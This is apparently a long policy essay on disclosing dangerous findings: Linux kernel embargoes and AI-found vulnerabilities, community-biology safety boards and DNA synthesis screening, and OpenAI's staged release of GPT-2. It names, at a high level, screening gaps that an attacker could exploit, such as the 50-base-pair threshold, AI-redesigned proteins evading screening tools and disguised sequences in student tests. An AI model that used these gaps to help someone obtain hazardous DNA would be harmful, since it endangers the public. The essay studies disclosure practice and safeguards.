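The third party was a researcher who goes by SiCk. In SiCk (2026), *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to oss-security that evening, the researcher denied having received a leak. Another developer, Brad Spengler, had publicly remarked that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. SiCk read this, worked out the flaw and built an exploit, without knowing there was an embargo. SiCk apologised to Kim, but called this standard practice once a security fix is in a public repository. Sam James of Gentoo thanked SiCk for correcting the record, and added in James (2026), *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the case "tells us a lot about how folks are quickly going from fixes -> exploits".

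Dirty Frag shows how little protection Openwall's exception for inconspicuous kernel fixes can give. Somebody recognized the security fix within two days, and checking every change for hidden security fixes gets easier as AI models improve at reading code. The distributions again had to hurry, and the full set of patches had still not arrived when iTnews published *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Because of the agreement to publish, defenders at least had Kim's full account within hours of attackers getting SiCk's exploit.

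### How long a secret lasts

Chen's report is a case of independent rediscovery, in which someone finds the same thing without having been told. A simple model shows how much this matters to an embargo. Suppose that outsiders find a flaw at an average rate of λ per day, and that the chance of it happening tomorrow is the same however long the secret has lasted. Divide an embargo of T days into n short slices. The secret survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − λT/n, and it has to survive all of them, so the slices' probabilities multiply. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches

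P(the secret survives T days) = e^(−λT).

The average time until rediscovery is 1/λ. If that average is 180 days, the chance that someone rediscovers the bug during a 14-day embargo is 1 − e^(−14/180), or about 7.5%. If it is 10 days, the chance is 1 − e^(−14/10), or about 75%.

| Average time to rediscovery | 5-day embargo | 14-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
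| 180 days | 2.7% | 7.5% | 15% | 39% |
| 60 days | 8% | 21% | 39% | 78% |
| 10 days | 39% | 75% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The average time to find a flaw can fall quickly, because the rates of independent searchers add up. If one team would need 180 days on average, the first of 18 such teams working separately would find the flaw in 10 days on average. The searchers are also getting better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

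Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The rate of rediscovery is unlikely to be constant, because rediscoveries come in bursts when many people start running the same new AI model in the same week. The model also counts every rediscovery as a loss, though an honest finder such as Chen will report the flaw privately and keep it secret. It leaves out leaks and people who, like SiCk, learn of a flaw from its fix. It also assumes that nobody knew of the flaw when the embargo began, which no one can check.

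Openwall's log allows a rough estimate of how often kernel embargoes end early. From January to October 2026, 17 kernel reports spent a total of about 154 days under embargo. Two of these embargoes ended early. One was Dirty Frag's, and the other, a week later, was supposed to last until 20 May but ended in under four hours. That is one every 77 days, which would put the risk over 14 days at about 17%. This figure rests on only two events and assumes a constant rate, which would have spread them out, yet both came within hours of the report. Dirty Frag, at least, was hardly a secret by the time it reached the list. The log also can't show whether an attacker had found any of the other 15 flaws. Those embargoes all lasted about as long as planned or longer, and the 12 that began after mid-May had a median length of five days. Short embargoes on kernel flaws therefore still seem to work most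 of the time.

### The kernel's rule

The kernel's developers had meanwhile lost patience with private reports of bugs found by AI. Their security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Willy Tarreau's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux ...*. Most of the reports were sound, but people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, and because the list was private, they couldn't see what others had already sent. On 17 May Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". In the longer passage that GamingOnLinux (2026) reproduces, he complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or pointing out that somebody had fixed the bug weeks before. He wrote that bugs found with AI were "pretty much by definition not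 secret".

The project had just changed its documentation to match. Anyone who uses AI to help identify a bug must now treat the bug as public. The Linux kernel documentation bases this rule on the security team's experience that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. In the terms of the model, the average time to rediscovery is so short that even a brief embargo has little benefit.

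The rule keeps only the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, private. Reporters should mention that they have one and send it only if a maintainer asks. This is a small staged release, like Openwall's delay for exploits. It is uncertain how much this helps, since AI tools can often generate reproducers, according to the same page, and SiCk needed only the fix. The rule also relies on reporters to say how they found a bug. Someone who wants the bug handled privately can omit that they used AI, and the team has no way to check.

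For bugs that people find without AI, the older procedure remains. The reporter writes to the maintainers of the affected code and usually copies in the security team. Once a robust fix exists, the team prefers to release it immediately. If the reporter or an affected party asks, it will wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow time for testing and distributing the update. This period starts when the fix is ready, while the one at linux-distros starts with the first message to the list. The advice is therefore to contact linux-distros late, because a reporter who writes before there is a fix may use up all 14 days allowed there waiting for it.

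The team keeps reports and discussions confidential indefinitely unless the reporter agrees to publish them, but it refuses to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid people to reveal what they learn. It says it cannot enter into one because it "is not a formal body". Companies that report flaws to it have to rely on its reputation.

### The argument over embargoes

On 28 April, the day before the Copy Fail announcement, Jeremy Stanley asked oss-security whether embargoes still made sense for bugs found with language models. In Stanley (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he worried that the companies running these models train them on users' conversations, so a report pasted into a chatbot might help another user find the same flaw. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any bug that came from a language model, and to stop embargoing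 such bugs.

His follow-up the next day, Stanley (2026), *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, was mainly about workload. His project was handling so many private reports that embargoes were being broken by accident before the distributions had enough warning. Overloaded developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still secret, and many resisted being told to stop. If reports were public from the start, anyone in the community could help, so on this view secrecy was slowing down repairs.

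Stanley also passed on colleagues' arguments for the existing system. Some business contracts promise that a model will not learn from a customer's data. Even without that promise, new material takes around six months to reach a public model, longer than his project's 90-day maximum. These points address the worry about training data, but not the possibility that someone else runs the same model on the same code. Other colleagues responded to that possibility by arguing that running the models is slow and expensive, so saying that others could repeat a search amounts to saying that anybody with enough time and money can find anything. This argument is more convincing for an obscure program than for the kernel, where the stream of duplicates shows that plenty of people are willing to pay.

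Lucas Holt objected that a finder who goes public should at least include a possible patch and shouldn't "just drop work on a random person". Stanley agreed, but said he was thinking of large and popular projects. Project size matters a great deal because hundreds of capable people may look at a public flaw in the kernel, while the sole maintainer of a small library may get no help and now has attackers reading the description. Torvalds also wanted patches, and told people who use AI to add something of their own to what it produces.

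The most forceful defence of secrecy came from the sales address of a company called ROI AI. ROI AI (2026), *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. The company had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and heard of no duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026), *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that many projects no longer answer invalid reports, so hearing of no duplicates is weak evidence that there were none. He added that secrecy can lengthen the time to a patch. Another honest researcher who finds the same bug will send the project a duplicate report, but if a criminal finds it, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. Bachmeyer therefore took duplicates as a signal to drop the embargo and hurry.

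Stanley concluded that he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful about what they typed into shared AI services. In Coopersmith (2026), *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an Oracle engineer listed the kernel and three projects that make DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, as appearing to share Stanley's doubts. Two of the three, BIND and Unbound, still used linux-distros in October. They gave about one or two days' notice, as BIND had done since January. A project that finishes its fix beforehand, as these presumably did, can hold a short embargo without much risk of rediscovery.

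### Deadlines for flaws that models find

The companies that run these searches on a large scale have also moved toward earlier disclosure since the summer. Anthropic reports flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. On 16 November it cut its default limit for keeping these flaws private from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, links the change to the greater likelihood that someone else will find the same flaw. On the same day Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported that Google's team would also shorten its limit, in two steps.

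| Organisation | Default limit | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | 14 days | first message to the list |
| Kernel security team | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | fix ready |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | report to the maintainer |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | report to the maintainer |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | report to the vendor |

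In the rediscovery model, cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 keeps the risk the same if others now find flaws three times as fast. If the average time to rediscovery has fallen from 180 days to 10, someone else will nearly always find the flaw before a 30-day embargo ends. But the maintainers need time to write a fix, so the limit can't shrink indefinitely as rediscovery gets faster.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for this with a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. When attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is 7 days, with 7 more on request. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. After a patch appears, it generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install the update. It also says it won't send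 a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a manageable pace.

That promise matters because maintainers are already far behind. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which maintainers had, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629, or about one in eight. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed. The dashboard and the ledger had also disagreed in September.

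Some of the reported flaws are not real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check and warns that they may contain false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could have spent on real fixes.

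Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates don't show that anyone else found the flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also read them as evidence of rediscovery, linking them to a warning that others would find the flaws while they waited. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) has better evidence, a count of 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody had evidently found these bugs first, even if they fixed them as ordinary bugs without realising that they were dangerous.

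For each finding, the ledger publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the description since publishing the hash. Any finder who has to keep quiet could use the same method to prove when they knew about a flaw without revealing it. Two finders can't use hashes to discover that they have the same bug, though, because their descriptions will differ.

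The shorter limits apply to reports that Anthropic makes from 1 January 2027. Older reports keep the 90-day limit, but IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, adds that serious flaws already past that limit get 30 more days, after which Anthropic will start to publish any that are still unfixed. No deadline applies to a flaw until Anthropic reports it to a maintainer. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The rest include an unknown number of real vulnerabilities that other people with similar tools could find.

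## Community biology: codes, safety boards and checks on projects and DNA

Community biologists' safeguards mostly apply before an experiment begins, when somebody asks which organisms it will involve, and again when a supplier receives an order for DNA. If those checks work, dangerous results should seldom occur. Community biologists have no equivalent of the linux-distros list, and they have hardly ever needed one.

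Members of community laboratories buy equipment online, much of it second-hand, and use it to grow glow-in-the-dark plants or build biological sensors. In *Extra-institutional science*, Eireiner (2025) describes a group in Ottawa that worked in a public library until the pandemic closed it. Many laboratories, Eireiner writes, hold art and teaching workshops in the same space where people are trying to start biotechnology companies.

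Nobody has a firm count of the people involved. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* reported more than 50 American spaces in 2017, with nearly 30,000 participants, but the participant count includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", many of whom have probably never done an experiment. DIYbio.org, the movement's main website, lists 64 community laboratories worldwide.

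Accounts of their training conflict too. Brookings says most DIY biologists have little or none, but two surveys suggest otherwise. In an early survey cited by Eireiner, 61.9% of respondents had studied biology at college or university, and 15.1% had studied it at doctoral level. In Eireiner's own 2021 survey, 21% of respondents worked in academia and another 35% used to. Only 152 people took part in that survey, while the DIYbio mailing list alone has more than 5,100 members, and people who work alone at home are less likely to see or answer a survey. Still, the two surveys are hard to dismiss because their results are similar.

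### The codes of 2011

DIYbio.org organised two congresses in 2011 to write a code of ethics for the movement. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Each congress drafted its own code, and *Code of Ethics* reproduces both. Nobody has formally revised them since, and DIYbio.org invites laboratories to adapt them.

The North American code has seven principles and the European code has ten, most of them a single short sentence. Both have the same safety principle, "Adopt safe practices." Both also call for transparency, open access to biotechnology, and its use only for peaceful purposes.

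Neither code includes instructions for handling a dangerous result. A member who found one could cite the principle of peaceful purposes to withhold it or the principle of transparency to publish it, and the delegates did not rank the two. The European delegates included sharing "results" under transparency, a word missing from the North American version, so a literal reading of their code favours publication. They also asked members to listen to concerns and respond honestly, but did not name anyone a member could take a concern to.

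### Boards, advice and house rules

Individual laboratories made more specific arrangements. Genspace in Brooklyn, the first community laboratory in the United States, recruited an outside advisory board in December 2011. According to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, the board's members come from universities, government and industry. They answer safety questions, help keep hazardous chemicals to a minimum and make sure the laboratory follows the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). They also review whether certain projects are appropriate for biosafety level 1, the lowest of four, which covers organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill.

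BioCurious, a laboratory in Silicon Valley, keeps a list of approved organisms. Anyone who wants to use an organism not on the list must ask the lab's safety committee, which can approve, modify or reject the experiment. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that everyone takes a safety course before working at the bench, whatever their education.

Such rules work without any knowledge of a member's character. They also keep the laboratory away from the organisms most likely to produce a dangerous result. An approved organism could still produce one unexpectedly, and the duties Kuiken lists for the Genspace board do not include deciding whether to publish such a result.

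For a few years, anyone, including people outside the larger laboratories, could send questions to Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service that DIYbio.org opened in January 2013. It had grants from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the Sloan Foundation. According to *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a panel of volunteers, many of them university biosafety officers, met to discuss each question and published an answer online. Publishing answers works much better for questions about waste disposal than for questions about dangerous findings, where a public answer might itself be a hazard.

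Some members worried about who else might read questions sent to the service. In June 2014, its organisers offered community laboratories a free poster and magnet to advertise it. Marc Juul replied on the mailing list that the service was "not anonymous in any way" and could bring people "a visit from the authorities" (*Free biosafety advice kits for community labs*, 2014). Questioners did not have to leave contact details, but Juul did not think this made them anonymous.

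The service has since closed. The closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, gives no explicit reason. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org, wrote in it that the experts often knew too little about a person's workspace to give a good answer, and he asked any foundation interested in supporting a biosafety programme to get in touch. The most likely reason therefore seems to be a shortage of money and volunteers' time.

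Juul was right that the authorities were interested. In 2012 the FBI held a meeting with DIY biologists and paid for people to attend. DIYbio.org had already chosen to cooperate, and *About DIYbio.org* describes treating the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency as partners rather than adversaries. Canada's public health agency hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. Britain's safety regulator offers them a contact point, but Eireiner found that those in Germany can struggle to work out which state agency to call. A finder who knows which official to contact can report privately, provided they are not afraid of the consequences.

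In February 2020, Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, began a Covid-19 programme that anyone could join. By late March, its chat workspace had nearly 2,000 registered users, and some were talking about collecting samples that might contain the virus. JOGL set up community biology's most ambitious safety board, whose ten members published 15 pages of biosafety guidelines by early April.

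The members then had to decide whether the board could forbid a project. Most preferred only to advise. They doubted that volunteers would accept orders from them, they had no procedure for approvals or appeals, and they feared liability if a project they had approved hurt someone. Decisions about excluding people stayed with JOGL's leaders. Late in 2020 the group RaDVaC, which had published instructions for a home-made Covid-19 vaccine, talked to JOGL about joining. By then the board had stopped meeting, but JOGL's leaders and two of its members held an informal call with RaDVaC, which did not join. People who knew of the call disagree about whether JOGL turned RaDVaC down, but some thought that having written guidelines had made it easier to say no.

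The guidelines had less visible influence on ordinary projects. JOGL required applicants for its small grants to tick a box confirming that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. Of 12 project participants who later gave interviews, nine knew of the guidelines. Eight of those nine had received a grant, and none of the other three had. The grant requirement evidently made people aware of the guidelines, but none of the 12 mentioned using them.

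Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) that people who debate new regulation tend to overlook how much DIY laboratories already regulate themselves. Sundaram asks whether unregulated work must be unsafe and whether oversight makes practice safer. Genspace and BioCurious are evidence that self-regulation exists, but it is harder to establish whether it prevents harm, because there are so few accidents or misuses to compare. Sundaram's point also does not extend to somebody working alone in a kitchen, who has no committee to consult.

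### A student team at iGEM

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), a student competition, has the most thorough checks on projects. Its teams spend much of a year engineering an organism or a biological system to do something useful. *iGEM 2021* (Moon, 2022) reports 350 projects and 7,314 participants that year, including some teams from community laboratories. By 2025 there were more than 400 teams, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada (2026). Many teams are backed by a university or school, so iGEM is less exposed than a public chat channel, but its own reviewers concentrate on what a team plans to build.

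A team that begins planning in spring first consults the white list of organisms, parts and activities that need no special permission. For anything else, it must submit a check-in form before it acquires or uses the material. Every team also completes a safety form describing the project, its risks and how the team will manage them. In 2021, the first version was due on 25 June and the final one, with an instructor's signature, on 1 October, according to iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2021). iGEM encourages students to fill in the forms themselves, presumably so that they think about the questions.

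*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* explains that two contractors examine iGEM entries. One uses software to screen the engineered parts for hazardous sequences, and the other has certified safety professionals review the projects. They pass serious concerns to iGEM's Safety and Security Committee, a group of volunteers that includes specialists and current and former regulators from several countries. iGEM can disqualify a team that falls short and may report it to the team's university.

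In 2016 a University of Minnesota team's attempt to build a gene drive got past all of these safeguards. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. The students worked in yeast, though the drive might later be used to control mosquitoes, and they also designed a second drive to reverse the first. iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives but assumed it had several years to write a policy. *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) notes that only 11 months passed between a key demonstration in yeast and the students' project.

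The team was not using pathogens or anything else iGEM considered especially risky, so it needed no special permission. The professional who read its safety form did not flag the project, and the university's biosafety office had no rule that gene drives must be reported. iGEM learned what the students were doing when they arrived to present it. The students had not produced a working gene drive, and leading researchers in the field did not consider the project dangerous, but iGEM counts it as a near miss. Vetting the students would not have helped, because they had thought about the hazards and spoke openly about them, but the people checking their forms did not know what to look for.

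The committee drafted a policy at that event and published it in February 2017. Teams may not work on gene drives without a special exception. To get one, they must persuade the committee that the project is safe and follow published laboratory safeguards. They must also join a call with outside experts, including an experienced gene-drive researcher and a current or former regulator. A team that hides such work can be disqualified. Because many students do not know or do not follow the rules, reviewers also read the general project descriptions and the teams' websites for signs of undeclared work.

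Six teams declared gene-drive projects in 2017 and 2018, and the committee found that all six had misunderstood the definition of a gene drive. After iGEM clarified the definition for 2019, Millett and colleagues knew of no further declarations. They acknowledge that the extra paperwork may have discouraged teams from working on gene drives. If so, the policy has prevented some risky projects and perhaps some useful ones, and nobody can tell how many of each.

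The committee sometimes approves requests that look alarming. In 2018 a European team wanted a gene from a disease-causing bacterium, which a Canadian supplier had already put into a harmless laboratory strain. The committee and the team's university were satisfied that the students could handle it safely. It was less clear whether the gene needed an export licence, because the relevant list names species, and this gene came from an unlisted relative of a listed bacterium. Canadian biosecurity officials could not say without a formal review. The students eventually found a supplier inside the European Union, and iGEM reported the ambiguity to the Australia Group, the group of states that maintains the list.

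The same year, a team from Bielefeld in Germany changed its project because of possible misuse. The students had planned to engineer bacteria that would break down electronic waste and recover the metal. They realised that somebody might use such bacteria to damage working electronics, and switched to a system for capturing metal dissolved in mine water. The original organism would have made a poor weapon, and it would have passed most biosecurity checks, which screen for diseases. The students had learned what to watch for from earlier Bielefeld teams that had worked on dual-use questions.

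They then surveyed others in the competition and received 249 responses from 39 countries. Of the respondents, 61% did not know what "dual use" meant, which is not surprising because most were students with little research experience. It is more worrying that 60% did not know of anyone to contact with a question or concern, because a person who recognises a danger but has nobody to tell may well ask in public.

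### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier can compare it with known dangerous sequences before making the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, make about 80% of the synthetic DNA used in research. They use software to check each order for similarity to regulated pathogens, and a person reviews anything it flags. They also check that the customer is a genuine user at a recognised institution or business.

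Suppliers check their customers, so an open laboratory can leave that vetting to them. The checks are awkward for people who work at home, because consortium members agreed to ship only to valid business addresses and to refuse home addresses and post office boxes. However, home experimenters quoted in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* say that suppliers do not enforce this rule well. A community laboratory can offer its members a business address and somebody to vouch for an order.

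Students have helped to test the checks on DNA. In 2013 an iGEM team from the University of Lethbridge in Canada tested whether an unusual way of encoding a protein could hide a hazardous gene from the screening software. Two companies examined test sequences and recognised them. In 2017 another Lethbridge team tried a more drastic disguise, and none of the five companies that took part identified the sequences. The students shared their results with the consortium and worked with it to strengthen its procedures. This is close to coordinated disclosure, and the students did not have to search for the right people to tell, because the consortium represented most of the industry.

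DNA synthesis screening in the United States was voluntary for years. A federal framework due to take effect in 2025 would have made it a condition of research funding, but an executive order paused the framework that May, and the government missed its 90-day deadline for revising it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the shift towards binding rules and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

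The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending about 11 October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

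Most community laboratories will not have to comply, because the policy binds only people who receive federal money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen every customer anyway, which would be simpler than running two systems. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can extend the rules to everybody and that the legislative text already exists. Until Congress does so, suppliers decide what checks to make on someone experimenting in a garage in the United States.

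The policy has other gaps. Suppliers need not screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length, and Esvelt thinks a determined person could exploit this. The policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work, and Endy is unsure that the institute will have the money.

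Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Researchers used open-source protein-design programs to redesign hazardous proteins and found that existing screening tools could not reliably recognise the new versions. After the tools were patched, two of the four the researchers retested could still miss some. A patch to screening software is less final than most patches to a text editor because nobody can list every sequence that might be harmful.

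People trying to improve screening also face an information hazard. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry reached the first target, up to a fifth of providers could still be doing no screening. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which companies might fill a dangerous order. Publishing each company's test results would press the worst ones to improve, but it would also identify them to attackers. Publishing only the industry's overall score would avoid identifying them but would remove much of the pressure to improve.

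Screening is possible because people usually need physical material to cause harm with a dangerous idea in biology, and a small number of companies supply much of that material. Someone who reads a working jailbreak can use it without ordering any material.

### A toxin sequence held back

Biology's clearest example of a staged release came from a government laboratory. In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in bacteria from an infant with botulism. They called it type H. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that each work against particular types, and at the time no antitoxin was known to work against type H.

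The researchers described the discovery in a medical journal but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which biologists would normally put in a public database. This alerted doctors to the unfamiliar toxin without giving anyone hoping to produce it the most useful detail. In the terms of the first section, the researchers accepted an attention hazard to avoid a data hazard. They kept the sequence private until tests showed that an existing antitoxin for type A neutralised the toxin. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, so the name "type H" is now doubtful.

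An embargo on a software flaw usually ends on a set date, whereas this one would end only when there was an effective antitoxin. That condition makes sense when release without a defence would be dangerous, but the embargo could have lasted indefinitely if no antitoxin had worked. Independent rediscovery was also a much lower risk than it is for a kernel bug, because very few laboratories were likely to come across this strain.

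Withholding the sequence also meant that fewer outside scientists could examine the claim that justified the secrecy, which was that the toxin was new and untreatable. A public laboratory could at least arrange for specialists to test antitoxins. A community laboratory that found something comparable would have to hand it to an institution that could arrange such tests, and would depend on that institution to decide when the danger had passed.

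### How much risk the laboratories pose

In 2026, people who regard community laboratories as a growing risk argue that several barriers are weakening at once. Novices can learn practical skills from trained biologists there and get missing knowledge from AI systems. Used equipment and 3D-printed parts make a laboratory cheaper, and some suppliers still do not screen orders. An escaped organism can reproduce and nobody can recall it, so they think it would be reckless to wait for an accident before making rules.

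Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave a similar reason for funding biosafety work with community laboratories, which it saw as "growing in number and undertaking increasingly sophisticated research". However, Eireiner reports that a Montreal laboratory closed its space in 2022, that a Toronto group appears to have gone dormant and that British groups lost members after the pandemic began.

The opposing view is that outsiders overestimate what the members can do. Kuiken, who has worked on safety with the movement for years, calls much of the alarm overblown and says that critics also underestimate the participants' ethics. According to Jefferson and colleagues, those doing the more sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists, and amateurs struggle even with rudimentary ones. Much of the skill is tacit, so people learn it by practice and cannot easily get it from written instructions.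 *Safe-by-Design*, from 2017, likewise notes "no recorded breakthroughs" in community laboratories, though it adds that the ambition was there.

These assessments are old, and the part about knowledge is the most outdated. Jefferson and colleagues were writing in 2014, when no chatbot could help a beginner work out why an experiment had failed. In a more recent evaluation by the research organisation RAND, an AI agent designed DNA segments for a harmless fluorescent protein, and the designs passed a laboratory test. This suggests that being an amateur limits people less than it did, although a person still has to do the work at the bench, where tacit skill may still matter. Some developers of open AI models now leave biological data out of training for related reasons.

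But much of the 2026 argument is about what any individual can do, with or without a community laboratory. Someone who has never joined a group can get help from an AI model and set up cheap equipment in a spare room. People who make this argument cite an illegal home laboratory that the authorities discovered in Las Vegas in 2026, which shows that someone can equip a laboratory outside any institution. The case is weaker evidence about a place such as BioCurious, where other people can see a member's work and a committee has to approve unfamiliar organisms. Closing such places would probably push some of their members into home laboratories, where nobody would review their projects.

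Surveys of members' education also leave the level of risk uncertain. If most members are trained, accidents through ignorance are less likely, and the idea of amateurs casually assembling a pathogen is less plausible. But trained people are also the most capable of producing a dangerous result. The best reason for reassurance is that the laboratories restrict themselves to low-risk organisms, but this protection works only if members follow the rules.

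There are almost no documented dual-use findings from community laboratories. The Bielefeld and Lethbridge cases came from university teams, and the toxin finding came from a public health department. RaDVaC caused concern because it encouraged people to test a vaccine on themselves, which is a safety problem rather than a discovery an attacker could use. The lack of cases may mean that the house rules work, that members rarely do research near the frontier, or that people who found something kept quiet about it. The movement therefore has almost no experience in handling a dangerous result, although it has a good deal in reviewing projects. Neither of the 2011 codes includes instructions for a member who finds such a result, and members can no longer ask the experts at DIYbio.org.

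## GPT-2 and the volunteers who copied it

Community biologists have hardly ever had to decide whether to publish a dangerous result. People in open machine learning faced that decision in 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 and outsiders set about copying it. By 2024, anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20, as Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). The episode is still worth studying because OpenAI and the people who copied its model explained their decisions in public. Their explanations make it possible to see what was achieved by a staged release, which means publishing in steps with time between them to watch for harm or prepare defences.

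### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

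OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In February it announced no schedule for releasing larger versions. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position in May, when it adopted "staged release" and published the second size of the model. It paused between releases so that people could study each model and its effects before the next one came out.

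| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others would publish something similar, what misuse OpenAI could see or infer, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the second size.

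### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI also gave the larger, unreleased models to selected researchers. By August it had four partners. Cornell University was studying whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether text was harder to detect after someone had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on chosen material.

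OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one of Cornell's groups found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the articles from the model's output, as a disinformation team presumably would. The credibility scores in the table come from a later Cornell survey. Doubling the model's size for the last stage of the release raised the score by only 0.19, which OpenAI gave as a reason to release the full model. That is a fair argument about a single article, but OpenAI had mostly feared text produced in bulk, and a score for finished articles doesn't measure how many bad drafts someone has to throw away.

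The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed in a laboratory setting that it could then produce propaganda for them.

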